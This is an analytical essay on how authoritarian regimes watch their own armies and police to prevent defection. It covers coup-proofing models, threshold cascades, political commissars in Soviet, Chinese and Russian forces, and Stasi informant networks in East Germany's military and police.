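# How regimes watch their own soldiers and police to prevent defection

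## Why rulers watch their own forces, and how defections spread

Governments that rule by force tend to watch their own soldiers and police as well as their citizens. When protest grows beyond what concessions can settle, a ruler depends on men who will clear a square or fire on a crowd when ordered, and some of them may refuse, go home or join the protesters. To identify such men early, regimes have posted political officers in army units (loyalists who openly teach doctrine and report on loyalty), recruited secret informants from the ranks, and recently begun using software to read soldiers' phones and messages. Rulers may also come to depend less on soldiers and police by replacing them with machines, so it matters how well the older method, surveillance, works.

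Rulers face what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him, but weakening it may leave him unprotected. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015). To prevent coups, a practice scholars call coup-proofing, rulers have split the army into rival forces, promoted relatives and members of their own ethnic group, rotated senior officers and built up a security service to watch the rest.

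McMahon and Slantchev think the standard account of the dilemma leaves something out, namely that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. Suppose he commands forces of strength *m*, the ruler's personal defences have strength 1, and a threat of strength *T* (an invasion or a rebellion) is on its way. Leaving aside differences in competence, each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the total strength. A loyal general who beats the threat keeps his present position, worth *b* on a scale where supreme power is worth 1. A disloyal one has to beat the ruler and then the threat, and the attempt costs him *c*. A coup therefore pays only if

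*m*/(*m* + *T*) × [*m*/(*m* + 1) − *b*] > *c*

With *m* = 3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the left side is about 0.19 when the threat has strength 1, so the general rebels, and about 0.08 when it has strength 6, so he stays loyal. On this account, the danger arises when the general knows the size of the threat better than the ruler does, because the ruler may then arm him against a rebellion that the ruler thinks is large and the general knows is small. The dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate gets closer to the army's, so the ruler would have a reason to listen in on officers even if none of them were plotting.

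The general in this model can rebel or fight, but he cannot stand aside. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds that option, because an army can also fail the ruler by not putting down an uprising. Paine argues that coups are not the main reason dictators fear competent armies. The added option changes the effect of a strong opposition, which makes power less worth seizing but also makes the ruler more likely to lose. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) points out that soldiers generally prefer not to fight on the losing side. Its review of earlier research includes the East German uprisings of 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declined to step in and large-scale defections followed.

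### Coups, desertion, refusal and changing sides

Forms of military disloyalty differ in how many people and how much planning they require. A coup aims at the centre of power. Its organisers have to coordinate, and they usually want to replace the leader while keeping the army and their own ranks intact. A deserter leaves to avoid danger and can do so alone. Soldiers can refuse orders individually or in a mutiny, a collective revolt in which they normally stay in the army and make demands, often about pay. Soldiers who change sides leave the army and join the opposition in open rebellion. Changing sides can also begin with individuals, far from the capital.

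Dworschak uses "defection" only for changing sides. A broader definition that also includes desertion and refusing orders to repress suits the ruler's problem better, because all three leave demonstrators unopposed.

Monitors look for all of these, but coup plots leave the most evidence because plotters must talk to one another beforehand. A conscript who decides at the barricade not to shoot may never have discussed it with anyone. McMahon and Slantchev cite Jonathan Powell's finding that parallel forces and extensive surveillance reduce both the risk of a coup and its chance of success. But Dworschak reports that Marianne Dahl found more soldiers defect to the opposition when rulers split their forces to guard against coups, because splitting them breeds grievances and makes soldiers harder to monitor.

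### A company of 100 soldiers

Defections are dangerous mainly because they spread. A soldier who lays down his rifle may be shot if he is the first to do so, but probably won't be if dozens have done it before him. Granovetter (1978) presents a simple model of such choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He used a riot as his example, but meant the model to cover any choice between two actions whose costs and benefits depend on how many others have chosen each. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before he will.

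In a hypothetical company of 100 soldiers, each man has a threshold, the number of others who must defect before he will. One man has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The man with threshold 0 defects first. That is enough for the man with threshold 1, their two defections are enough for the man with threshold 2, and the cascade continues until all 100 have defected.

If the regime removes the man with threshold 1 before anything happens, the first soldier still walks out, but the chain stops there because the next in line is waiting for two departures and has seen one. (Granovetter replaced the missing man with a second man with threshold 2, which leads to the same result.) The company's average willingness to defect has hardly changed, yet 98 men stay at their posts, which is the simplest form of the argument for early detection.

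The result depends heavily on which soldier the security service removes. If it removes the one with threshold 60 instead, 60 men defect before the chain stops. The soldier who complains most may not be the one whose removal would stop it early. A threshold combines everything that makes a person more or less willing to defect, and Granovetter stresses that two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics.

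Real thresholds would hardly be spread so evenly, and Granovetter gives a general rule for any spread. If *F*(*x*) is the share of the group with thresholds of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the share that has acted by time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the process comes to rest where *F*(*r*) = *r*. He tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. While the curve is narrow, only a few people ever act. As it widens the number creeps up to about six, and then, at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it leaps to nearly 100.

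The same rule locates the tipping point, the number of departures above which a chain continues by itself. With a standard deviation of 10, it lies just above 14. Left alone, the company loses about one man. If the ten readiest soldiers left together, their departure would meet the thresholds of only about seven soldiers, all of them already gone, so nobody would follow. If the sixteen readiest left, the total would grow to 18, then 24, 46 and 98.

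An order to fire on a crowd can act as a common shock, lowering many thresholds at once. If every threshold in this company drops by 5, a cascade no longer needs a critical number of defectors to start it. About two men defect without waiting for anyone else, and nearly everyone follows step by step, although no individual stood out the week before. Granovetter insists that thresholds depend on the situation and that people do not keep the same one from one riot to the next. A loyalty file compiled in quiet times may therefore be accurate for those times but fail to show how soldiers will respond to an order to fire.

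The absence of defections is weak evidence that the security service removed the right man, because defection often fails to spread even without monitoring. Suppose each company is a random draw of 100 men from a large army in which thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 percent. By Granovetter's calculation, 37 percent of such companies contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent contain exactly one such man and nobody with a threshold of 1. So in just over half of the companies, at most one man defects, even with no informants. Friendships can help defection spread or stop it. If a soldier gives friends double weight, and 48 of 100 men have left, including 15 of his 20 friends, he perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, which is enough to move a man whose threshold is 50. Yet when Granovetter's collaborators simulated such ties, a chain that would otherwise have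 reached all 100 people usually stopped after one.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, raise a more serious objection to relying on one well-chosen removal. Granovetter's people obey their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let them err, giving a person with threshold *T* the following probability of acting when *L* percent of the group is already active:

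1/(1 + *e*^(*s*(*T* − *L*)))

Here *s* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. At *s* = 0.2 the average error is only 3 percent, but errors are common close to the threshold. A man waiting for two defections who has seen one goes anyway with a probability of about 45 percent. The gap left by the missing man therefore no longer reliably stops the chain, and the outcome depends far less on exactly who is in the group. Chains can even start where nobody has threshold 0, more readily in larger groups. The model also lets people change their minds and drop out again. A deserter can do that less easily than a rioter, so in an army chance departures would tend to accumulate.

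### Opinions that soldiers keep to themselves

To remove the right men, a ruler would have to know their thresholds, which the men have strong reason to conceal. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) bases a theory of revolution on this concealment. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real opinion and stating a safe one.

In Kuran's model, a person choosing a public position weighs reputation and integrity. Reputation means the rewards and punishments his position brings him, and a side with more supporters can offer more of both. Integrity matters because people find it unpleasant to say what they do not believe, and more so the further their words are from their beliefs. Kuran later added, in an interview with Mounk, that this discomfort varies with the person and the context. The person ignores how his position might affect the country's future, because one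 person among so many can hardly change it. He therefore backs the regime in public until he expects the opposition to be large enough to make joining it the better choice for him, which gives him a threshold in Granovetter's sense.

In one of Kuran's numerical cases, nobody openly supports the opposition, and the regime looks unshakeable. If people came to expect that slightly more than 20 percent were against the regime, weighted by influence so that a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a remote peasant, public support would shift entirely to the opposition. If they expected less than 20 percent, open opposition would fall back to zero. In another case, a fifth of the population privately wants a complete change of order, but an observer counting open dissenters would again find none.

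Kuran applies this to the army that failed Tsar Nicholas II in February 1917. Both friends and enemies of the regime thought the Petrograd garrison was reliable. But the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and the recruits who had replaced them were closer in mood to the civilians. Their units fell apart when they met the crowds, and the dynasty collapsed within four days. Louis XVI also had no idea of what was coming in 1789, even though specialised police watched virtually every part of the French population.

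Much of the evidence for hidden discontent comes from accounts given after the old regime fell, when, as Kuran himself notes, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against it. The surprise is better documented than the private opinions that are supposed to explain it.

Granovetter noted that a threshold is a disposition, which is hard to measure with confidence before the person acts. Researchers can infer thresholds afterwards from the order in which people acted, then look for traits that predict them. He describes how David Dozier tried this with the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages, fitting his equations on 18 villages and predicting the other five. When the traits explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than ordinary methods. When they explained more than half, it predicted far better, although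 some of the traits could not have been measured in advance. The villagers also were not hiding their intentions from a secret police, as soldiers considering defection might be.

Concealment can also help the ruler. Soldiers who hide their doubts from an informant also hide them from each other, so a company in which most men would defect if they knew the others' views may stay in place for years. A clumsy purge can therefore backfire. In Kuran's model, revealing how many people have been pretending can be enough to start a movement against the ruler, and arresting a fifth of a regiment would show soldiers that many of their comrades had been pretending.

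### The stages of monitoring

To stop defections early, a regime must do four things. It must gather signs of disloyalty from sources such as political officers' reports, informants' gossip and the contents of phones. It must decide whom to flag as possibly disloyal, though most men are not about to defect and some of those flagged will be false positives, meaning loyal soldiers wrongly suspected. It must act on the flags, by transfer, dismissal, arrest or worse, before those men reach the street. And it must deter the rest. Fear of being reported can raise the threshold at which unflagged soldiers would defect, but it also leads them to hide the signs that monitors look for.

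## Political officers inside military units

Political officers live in military units and openly watch for disloyalty, so the soldiers around them know roughly why they are there. Matthews (2022) describes the usual system in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*. The regime recruits candidates from groups it has reason to trust, trains them to gather intelligence inside a unit and commissions them into the armed forces. Each officer watches his assigned unit for suspicious behaviour. If he sees a threat, he reports it to the regime, often through the ruling party, and the regime then acts against the suspects. His presence may also deter plots.

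The party channel matters most when the suspect is the commander, who could hold back any report that had to go through him. In the Soviet army, according to *The land of victorious militarism* (Golts, 2025), commanders from company level upward had a deputy for political work, known as a zampolit. The zampolit regularly reported on the state of the unit and on the conduct and views of his immediate superior. Reports on senior officers went to the Communist Party's Central Committee, whose officials had the final say on who could command a division, a nuclear submarine or anything larger. A commander's career therefore depended partly on what his own deputy wrote about him. An officer who wanted a divorce also had to discuss it before his unit's party committee, which always ended in a reprimand that blocked his next promotion.

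Much of a political officer's monitoring concerns the mood of the whole unit. In *Experience in organizing and conducting military-political work during the special military operation*, Maneyev and Derzhavin (2026) list the indicators for Russia's National Guard, an internal security force, including what the men know and think about state policy, the prevailing opinion on the aims of the fighting, attitudes to commanders, relations within the unit and discipline. Political officers also counsel individual soldiers and assess their psychological state.

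A report on general mood could easily miss the start of a cascade. In the hypothetical company of 100 soldiers, removing the man with threshold 1 stopped the cascade, but a political officer who surveyed the company's mood before and after would have noticed almost no difference. Individual talks might do better, but soldiers may hide their views because they know a political officer is asking.

Political officers also control news, which may matter as much as the information they gather. Maneyev and Derzhavin write that units at the front can go for days without outside contact, leaving commanders and political officers as the men's only source of reliable information. They want briefings to reach soldiers before rumours or enemy propaganda do. They are concerned with morale in combat, but controlling news can also limit defection, because a soldier responds to the number of defections he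 believes have happened. If a political officer can keep his men from learning of a mutiny in the next battalion, many of them will not reach their threshold for defecting, even if he has not identified any potential defectors. This works only while he controls the news, which is harder in a capital city, where many people have phones, than in a trench.

### From the Red Army to shared command in China

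The Bolsheviks had to staff the Red Army with officers they distrusted, many of whom had served the Tsar, so they attached a commissar to each one. According to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars*, the commissar held the same rank as the officer and could countermand his orders or remove him. Requiring two men to approve every order makes an army safer for the party but slower in battle. Soviet leaders strengthened the commissars when they were nervous about the army's loyalty and weakened them when the army had more influence. They restored the commissars' authority over commanders in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion, and withdrew it in October 1942, leaving commanders in sole charge with political deputies under them.

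China's People's Liberation Army has kept shared command. Each unit at the regiment or brigade level and above has a military commander and a political commissar of equal standing. Both answer to a party committee inside the unit, which makes major decisions collectively. The commander leads on operations and training, while the commissar leads on party affairs, discipline and much of personnel policy. Political instructors do work similar to the commissar's in battalions and companies.

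Under this arrangement the political officer can hinder a commander as well as report on him, because a commander who wants to move troops against the leadership must win over his commissar or get rid of him. If one commander in 100 were willing to move against the leadership, one commissar in 100 were willing to go along, and the two men's loyalties were independent, both would be willing in only one unit in 10,000. But if half of the disloyal commanders could persuade their commissars after years of working together, the figure would be one unit in 200. The protection therefore depends heavily on keeping commanders and commissars from becoming too close.

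Shared command is also better suited to preventing coups than to preventing refusals to obey orders. The commander and the political officer must both agree to march on the capital, but either of them can stall an order to clear protesters from a square. The ruler then needs the other officer to report the refusal quickly and carry out the order himself.

The Chinese party leadership supplements commissars with disciplinary rules and inspectors. *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025) describes guidelines, released in January 2025, that specify which failures in party leadership, political discipline and military preparedness call for punishment. Five days later a senior general told the army's discipline inspectors to enforce the rules more strictly. Morris and Gao interpret this as concern that the army was not heeding Xi Jinping's warnings about corruption. If they are right, placing a commissar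 beside each commander had not been enough to stop officers from misusing money, and some commissars presumably knew. The party also asks for loyalty to Xi personally. In May 2026 its newspaper, *People's Daily*, called on the armed forces to "be accountable to Chairman Xi" (Chinascope's translation).

Non-communist regimes have also used political officers, which is why Matthews avoids "commissar" as a general term. The Chinese Nationalists copied the Soviet system in the 1920s and later took it to Taiwan. Late in the Second World War, Nazi Germany appointed officers to teach its doctrine to the troops. Like the communist states, these regimes had a ruling party that could supply loyal men and receive their reports.

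### Fewer coup attempts, but little help once one begins

Matthews tested whether political officers protect rulers from coups, using a sample of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. He reasoned that if political officers uncover plots, regimes that have them should face fewer coup attempts, and if they can also resist a coup in progress, more of those attempts should fail. He found strong evidence that regimes with political officers face fewer attempts, and concluded that the officers are highly effective at detecting coups but not at resisting them.

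He attributes this to where the regime places its political officers. To hear what officers say in every barracks, it has to scatter them across the army, so each is alone among men he may have to report. They communicate with party officials or superiors rather than with one another. This helps the regime uncover a plot gradually, since two political officers may each notice half of it and someone above them can combine their reports. But once the plotters act, each political officer is isolated and has no troops of his own, so they can arrest him or cut his telephone line.

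Unlike political officers, rival armed forces can fight plotters, but they sit outside the barracks where the plotting happens. Matthews's *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader, and that capture is less likely when the leader has a presidential guard. A ruler who wants warning as well as protection therefore has reason to pay for both political officers and a rival force.

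Part of the pattern could also come from which plots survive long enough to become attempts. Suppose there are 20 plots, ten clumsy ones with a 20 percent chance of success if launched and ten careful ones with a 60 percent chance. Without political officers, all 20 go ahead and about eight succeed, or 40 percent. Now suppose political officers uncover nine of the clumsy plots and four of the careful ones, but do nothing once a coup begins. Seven attempts remain and about four succeed, or 54 percent. The ruler faces about half as many successful coups, but each attempt is more likely to succeed. So if the success rate of attempts is roughly the same with and without political officers, the officers may be giving some help during coups that is hidden by the greater skill of the remaining plotters.

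The number of coup attempts is also hard to interpret. A year without one may mean that a political officer discovered a plot, that his presence deterred one, or that nobody wanted to overthrow the ruler. A ruler may not care whether political officers discover plots or deter them, but the difference matters for judging how well they identify disloyal individuals, because deterrence can work even when they do this badly.

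A more serious difficulty is that strong ruling parties may both appoint political officers and suffer fewer coups for other reasons. Matthews notes that earlier research credits parties themselves with lowering the risk, because they hand out jobs and benefits and give elites settled rules for sharing power. By the early 1980s no communist party had lost power to a coup by its own army, but communist regimes generally had both a disciplined party and political officers, so it is unclear from their record alone which of the two prevented coups. Conversely, rulers have most reason to appoint political officers when they already fear a coup, which would make the officers look less effective than they are.

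Mozambique, Matthews's opening example, shows both problems. FRELIMO, the ruling party, survived a coup attempt in 1975, the year of independence, and placed political officers in the army in 1978. The country then went more than 40 years without a coup, despite a long civil war of the kind that usually makes coups more likely. This timing is consistent with FRELIMO introducing political officers in response to a threat and then benefiting from them. But FRELIMO had also reorganised itself as a Marxist-Leninist party in 1977, which may have brought the army under control by other means. Luck could also have played a part. A country with a 5 percent risk of a coup attempt every year would still have about a one in eight chance of going 40 years without one.

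It seems reasonable to believe that political officers reduce coup attempts, since the mechanism is plausible and the statistical evidence also suggests it. However, it is uncertain how much of the reduction is due to them rather than to the ruling party. The best way to separate the two would be to study regimes that introduced or abolished political officers while the ruling party stayed much the same, but there are few such cases.

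It is also unclear how far the finding applies to soldiers who refuse orders or go home, because, unlike plotters, they may do nothing beforehand that a political officer would notice. Once refusals begin to spread, the political officer is in much the same position as during a coup, alone in the unit and reporting to superiors who need time to respond.

### Did Soviet political officers become the commanders' allies?

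Colton (1979), in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority*, doubted that political officers had controlled the Soviet army at all. He argued that the party's organs inside the army had come to have few of the features of effective control. The commissars and their successors had worked as allies of the commanders, and relations between the army and the party were stable because both wanted many of the same things. Most Western scholars instead credited the party's organs for the Soviet Union's six decades without a military takeover, because they thought these organs restrained a military with interests opposed to the party's.

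Such an alliance could form because the zampolit and the commander both had reason to send good news upward. The zampolit shared responsibility for his unit's morale and discipline, so a report describing widespread drunkenness and grumbling would have reflected badly on him as well as on the commander. He also had to live alongside the man he was reporting on.

Golts's account of the appointments system suggests that a zampolit could restrain his commander without being his enemy, as long as the commander knew that his deputy wrote to the people who decided on promotions. This kind of control can produce very little open conflict, because officers avoid giving cause for a bad report. It can also create the common interests that Colton observed. If the party promotes only officers who have passed its political checks for 20 years, the generals will tend to agree with the party, partly because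 of the checks.

Colton's evidence was also probably biased. As one reviewer noted, he drew on the military press and the published memoirs of wartime commanders. Soviet censors had approved all of this material and had little reason to let generals complain in print about the party's representatives. Golts, however, mainly describes what the rules allowed and gives no figures for how often a zampolit's report ended a career. He does say that zampolits were known in the army as idlers, talkers and informers, and their reputation as informers suggests that they did report on others and were resented for it.

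Colton and Matthews may both be right, because a political officer runs different risks in hiding discontent than in hiding a plot. If he omits complaints about food or leave from a report, he risks little and stays on good terms with his commander, but he could lose his life for concealing a coup. He may therefore report treason reliably and cover up bad morale. A ruler worried about coups can tolerate this, but low morale is what he would most need to know about before ordering the same unit to fire on a crowd. In addition to zampolits, Soviet leaders assigned security-service officers to the army's divisions, and these officers had their own reporting line.

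### Russia's revival of political officers

The Soviet political directorate disappeared with the Soviet Union, and the department that replaced it in the 1990s had little influence. Golts reports that the Russian army and navy had 17,500 "educators" in 2008 and had cut more than 12,000 of them by 2010. The defence ministry brought back deputy commanders for educational work in 2013. In July 2018 President Vladimir Putin created a Main Military-Political Directorate under a deputy defence minister, with political deputies planned from the company up to the military district.

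Writing that September, Golts (2018) described plans to give every company-level commander a political assistant with the rank of sergeant and to put a soldier-agitator in every tank crew. The draft regulations called for research into the troops' political and psychological state and for measures to "prevent extremism". Golts thought the Kremlin feared losing control of the army in a "color revolution", the name for the mass protests that had brought down governments in several neighbouring countries.

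In September 2020 Putin added political work to the duties of the National Guard, then about 340,000 strong, as The Moscow Times' *Putin Recreates Soviet-Era Political Supervision Over National Guards* (2020) reported. This extension is the most directly relevant to defection because the Guard is an internal force that a Russian ruler could use against demonstrators. Its head, Viktor Zolotov, said the purpose was moral and psychological support. According to Raam op Rusland's *National Guard adopts ideological training without an ideology*, headlines about returning commissars were inaccurate, and the change did not really restore political officers.

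Whether these officers can check their commanders depends largely on whom they report to. In 2018 an official of the defence ministry's public council said that political staff would form a separate command chain down to company level, according to ISW (2019), an American research group. Maneyev and Derzhavin describe political officers in the National Guard as more dependent on commanders during the war in Ukraine. The commander of a tactical group, a force assembled for operations, set the aims and timing of political work, and political officers submitted their briefing material for his approval a day in advance. He would not necessarily see a confidential report about himself, but he directed the work of the people who would write it. Russia also lacks a ruling party comparable to the Soviet one. The army's political directorate has its own status within the armed forces, but its head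 is a deputy defence minister, so he reports to the ministry's leadership rather than to a political party outside it.

The number of political officers in Russia's army has grown quickly. In May 2026 Viktor Goremykin, the deputy minister in charge, said that the staff of the political bodies had "more than tripled", mainly through new posts at unit level (Goble 2026, *Has Putin Lost Faith in His Military Commanders in Ukraine?*). He gave no totals, and the army itself had expanded during the war, so the number of political officers per soldier probably rose by less. Goremykin was speaking for Political Officers Day, a holiday Putin had created that year, and he also said that political officers frequently take command in critical situations. Eurasia Daily Monitor notes that they may do so with the regular officers' agreement, or may be taking over from commanders who have failed or are not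 following Moscow's orders. It adds that so far they lack the early commissars' power to overrule officers.

Much of political officers' official work aims to make service more rewarding. Savelev (2026) interviewed Goremykin that November in *Армия и общество* ("Army and Society"), and the general cited 1.2 million nominations for state awards and 631 garrison welfare points that help soldiers and their families. Such benefits could make a soldier less willing to defect, and give him something to lose if he does, without anyone having to find out what he thinks.

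Eurasia Daily Monitor argues that the expansion may backfire. It says that many officers and soldiers despise political officers, and that commanders may resent their interference. Units could lose cohesion, and some officers might back a politician who promised to abolish the system in the struggle to succeed Putin. Golts also reports contempt for political officers among former servicemen who have left Russia, though they are unlikely to be typical of those who stayed. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast about a succession that has not taken place, and officers who resent political officers may still be unwilling to join a coup.

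The regime's stability during the war counts against the more alarming version. CNA (2025), an American defence research organisation, judged relations between Russia's military and civilian leaders to be stable and resilient as of April 2025, even after early defeats and the armed rebellion of the Wagner mercenary company. It emphasised censorship, better benefits for soldiers and defence workers, volunteers' donations to the army and the removal of dozens of senior defence officials. It also warned that a sharp fall in state funds could destabilise these relations, because important groups were loyal partly for material reasons. Political officers may have contributed to the stability, but their effect is hard to separate from the effects of heavy spending on soldiers and the silencing of opponents.

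Desertion has been much harder to contain. Golts writes that tens of thousands of servicemen have left their units, more than 1,000 from a single division, and concludes that political work has failed to maintain morale. Ukrainian military intelligence put desertions from Russia's Central Military District alone at more than 25,000 between November 2024 and July 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Over 25,000 Russian troops desert from Central Military District in nine months*. Ukraine has an interest in reporting a high figure, and nobody knows how many men would have left without political officers. Men fleeing a front line also face different choices from police officers confronting a crowd. Even so, Russia has had large-scale desertion but no coup by its regular army while expanding its political staff, as one would expect if political officers are better at uncovering conspiracies than at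 keeping individual soldiers from leaving.

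## Secret informants among soldiers and police

Soldiers know who their political officer is, but not which of the men they eat, drink and stand guard with are secret informants. East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi, or MfS in its own files) ran large informant networks in the army, the border troops and the police. This is the best-documented case because the ministry's surviving records give the numbers of informants, suspects pursued and men who deserted despite the surveillance.

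*Richtlinie 1/58*, the Stasi's 1958 guideline on informants, defined them as people who had committed to working secretly with the Stasi. It also called them the Stasi's most important means of fighting the hidden activity of the "class enemy". By 1989 the Stasi had about 189,000 informants, or one for every 89 East Germans, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the German Federal Archives. Most cooperated out of conviction, fewer for money, and fewer still because the Stasi blackmailed them. More than half belonged to the ruling party, the SED, and on average they kept reporting for six to ten years or longer.

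Conscripts cannot have fitted this pattern well, since they served for only 18 months and few were party members. According to Schultke's 1997 article in the German journal APuZ, 7.9 percent of conscripts in the border troops belonged to the party, compared with more than 96 percent of officers and warrant officers. A border company usually had eight to ten informants. If nine of them were conscripts, the Stasi had to recruit six new ones every year to keep the network the same size. It placed them in the companies through the training regiments. They were as young as the men they watched and often bad at keeping their work secret.

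### How a remark became a case

Each informant reported to a handling officer, a full-time Stasi employee who managed about 35 informants in the border troops. The officer usually came to the company and met each of them for 30 to 40 minutes. Meeting all 35 once a month would take about 20 hours. To avoid discovery, informants wrote down almost nothing, so they reported from memory or spoke into a tape recorder. The officer therefore often heard about a remark well after the soldier had made it, and perhaps from only one witness.

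Handling officers elsewhere had fewer informants. A citizens' committee's analysis of the Stasi's Dresden office found that officers there usually ran 15 to 30 each and also kept files on suspects (Bürgerkomitee Dresden 1992). In the central department that watched the police, officers ran an average of eight (Wunschik 2009, *Hauptabteilung VII*).

Schultke suspects that informants in the border troops learned most on the soldiers' weekly evening out, when men went to local pubs in groups of four or five. Many drank heavily and then talked about what they really thought of the state, or even about plans to desert. In a company of 100 with ten informants, a soldier who went out with three comrades chosen at random would have about a 28 percent chance of sitting with at least one informant. After five such evenings with different companions, the chance would be about 80 percent. In practice,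 soldiers chose whom they went out with, so an informant had to befriend the right people.

In each border company the Stasi singled out six to eight soldiers for informants to watch. Some had criticised the state, had contacts in the West or held pacifist views. Others came from troubled families or seemed weak in character. The Stasi also looked for men who were unsure about using their weapons, the sign closest to refusing an order to shoot. Such doubts were not rare. In the mid-1980s the Stasi wrote that most conscripts served because the law required it, and that their unwillingness to fire was a frequent cause of conflict on duty.

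Officers wrote a secret assessment of every soldier every six months, and a bad one could lead the Stasi to assign an informant to watch him. If a suspicion seemed serious, the Stasi could open one of two grades of formal case. In an "operational check on a person", it gathered information to check whether the suspicion was justified. An "operational procedure" was a fuller investigation of someone it already suspected of an offence.

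Procedures were much more likely than checks to lead to prosecution. According to Wunschik's figures for the central police department, procedures led to 45 of its 68 criminal investigations between 1981 and 1984 and checks led to the other 23, although the department later had three to four times as many checks as procedures under way. In 47 of the 68 cases, the suspect was jailed during the investigation.

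An informant's report could also lead to prosecution for loose talk. APuZ quotes a defence lawyer's account of young civilians in a Weimar pub who joked about leaving for the West by hitchhiking through Poland to the Soviet Union, going on to the desert and hiring a camel. Somebody evidently reported them, because the Stasi arrested three of them at five the next morning. A court sentenced each to more than a year in prison. The official statistics presumably counted them as prevented escapes.

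### More than 22,000 informants in the army's part of the network

Main Department I of the Stasi watched the defence ministry, the army and the border troops. Within the army it used the name "Administration 2000". Wenzel's *Die Grenztruppen der DDR und die Schleusungen des MfS* describes how the department kept offices at military headquarters, so officers could know where it worked without knowing who informed for it. The department did not answer to the army leadership, so commanders could not tone down informants' reports about them.

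In 1986 the department was responsible for almost 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees. It ran 22,585 informants in 1987, and in 1989 it had 2,223 posts, half of them for officers who handled informants. Because these figures come from different years, they give only approximate ratios of one informant for every 13 people and 20 informants for each handling officer. By this estimate, informants were almost seven times as common among these soldiers and employees as in the general population.

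Yet in 1988 the department conducted only 312 checks and 59 procedures, or about one case for every 800 people it was responsible for and one for every 61 informants. If each case had relied on a single informant, more than 98 percent of informants would not have contributed to any case that year.

The ratio of informants to soldiers is somewhat misleading, because some of the informants were neither soldiers nor civilian employees of the armed forces. The total also includes "societal collaborators", who worked less secretly and usually supported the state openly, so their comrades would have been careful around them anyway. Wenzel describes how the department also spied on West German forces up to 50 kilometres beyond the border and maintained hidden passages for its agents, 30 to 50 of them in each border regiment's sector. Some of its posts and informants therefore had little to do with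 the loyalty of East German soldiers.

It is less clear why so many informants led to so few cases. Perhaps few soldiers said anything worth investigating, because they were either content or afraid of informants. Some informants may also have reported trivial matters to satisfy their handlers without harming the men they lived with.

The number of formal cases also leaves out much of what the Stasi did. In 1980 its work led to 237 transfers in the border troops alone, almost two-thirds of the number of cases in the department's whole area in 1988. It was presumably easier to transfer a conscript than to investigate a man who would soon go home. Even so, transfers were rare compared with suspicions. If they were spread evenly over the roughly 50,000 border troops, a company of 90 would have lost one man about every two years, while informants were watching about seven of its soldiers at any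 time.

### One police officer in eleven

The Stasi watched the police through Line VII, which consisted of Main Department VII in Berlin and its branches in the districts and counties. In the 1950s, Line VII had a small staff and looked only at interior ministry employees who attracted attention. Later it tried to screen every police officer, at work and in private life. Main Department VII grew from 38 employees in 1958 to 319 by the late 1980s, with another 510 in the districts and 264 officers in the counties.

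Wunschik estimates that about one police officer in eleven was an informant, or more than 5,000 of almost 60,000. Some of them worked for other parts of the Stasi, which often quarrelled with Line VII over them. Line VII ran about 4,000 informants, including some outside the police, such as prisoners and migrants in a reception centre.

Each year Line VII completed about 550 checks and had about 50 procedures under way. About one employee in 100 was therefore under direct scrutiny, and some 150 people a year, mostly police officers, lost their jobs. The Stasi may have warned, transferred or kept watching some of the people in the other 450 or so cases, so those cases were not necessarily false positives. A dismissal also does not prove that someone was disloyal.

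People watched by the Stasi's Line VII were about eight times as likely to face a formal case as those watched by Main Department I. One possible reason is that most police officers had chosen a long career, so the Stasi could not simply wait for an officer it distrusted to finish his service. Police officers may also have had more chances to break the law.

Many investigations had little to do with politics. In the early 1980s the central department's work led to about 17 criminal investigations a year. About 40 percent concerned theft or customs offences, 20 percent treason and other crimes against the state, and 16 percent attempts to leave the country. The districts and counties handled far more cases and may have had a different mix. The Stasi may also have sometimes used a theft charge to get rid of an officer it distrusted for other reasons. But Wenzel lists the discovery of ordinary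 crime among Main Department I's tasks, so the Stasi evidently expected its military informants to report theft as well as disloyalty.

This makes it harder to judge the network by its results. A department can produce a steady flow of justified dismissals for theft or smuggling and still know little about who would defect in a crisis.

The Stasi also looked hard for spies. Wunschik thinks Western efforts to spy on the police were probably limited, yet the Stasi's Main Department VII wanted officers to believe there were "spies and other enemies" in the interior ministry. This belief could make officers more willing to report one another, but it could also fill the files with reports of harmless contacts.

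The police force most relevant to the study of defection is the barracked riot police, which East Germany created after the 1953 uprising to put down internal unrest. According to Stasi-Mediathek, Stasi officers worked on site in riot-police uniform to track incidents and discontent and identify potential deserters. The force had about 14,000 men, at least 64 of whom refused to act against demonstrators in October 1989. The Stasi conducted some 85 checks and five procedures a year, or about one case for every 156 men, for reasons such as contacts with the West. Superiors punished more than 700 men a year for breaches of discipline, mostly drunkenness or absence without leave. If these breaches were early signs of disloyalty, the Stasi had far too many suspects to follow; otherwise, it had to find the few serious cases among a lot of ordinary misbehaviour.

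### How border guards watched each other

Guards at the border with West Germany worked at the fence, which gave them a chance to desert that few other soldiers had. The border troops therefore sent them out in armed pairs so that each man could watch the other. Officers announced the pairs only an hour before duty and kept good friends apart, since friends might desert together. If one man ran, the other had orders to shoot at him, as at anyone else who crossed the border illegally.

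The short notice made it hard for two willing men to find each other. In a hypothetical company of 100, two soldiers would each desert if his partner agreed, and ten others are informants. If officers form the pairs at random, each of the two has a 1 in 99 chance of standing guard with the other on any given shift, and is ten times as likely to be paired with an informant. Even if the two are paired, neither knows that the other is willing, and whoever speaks first takes a serious risk.

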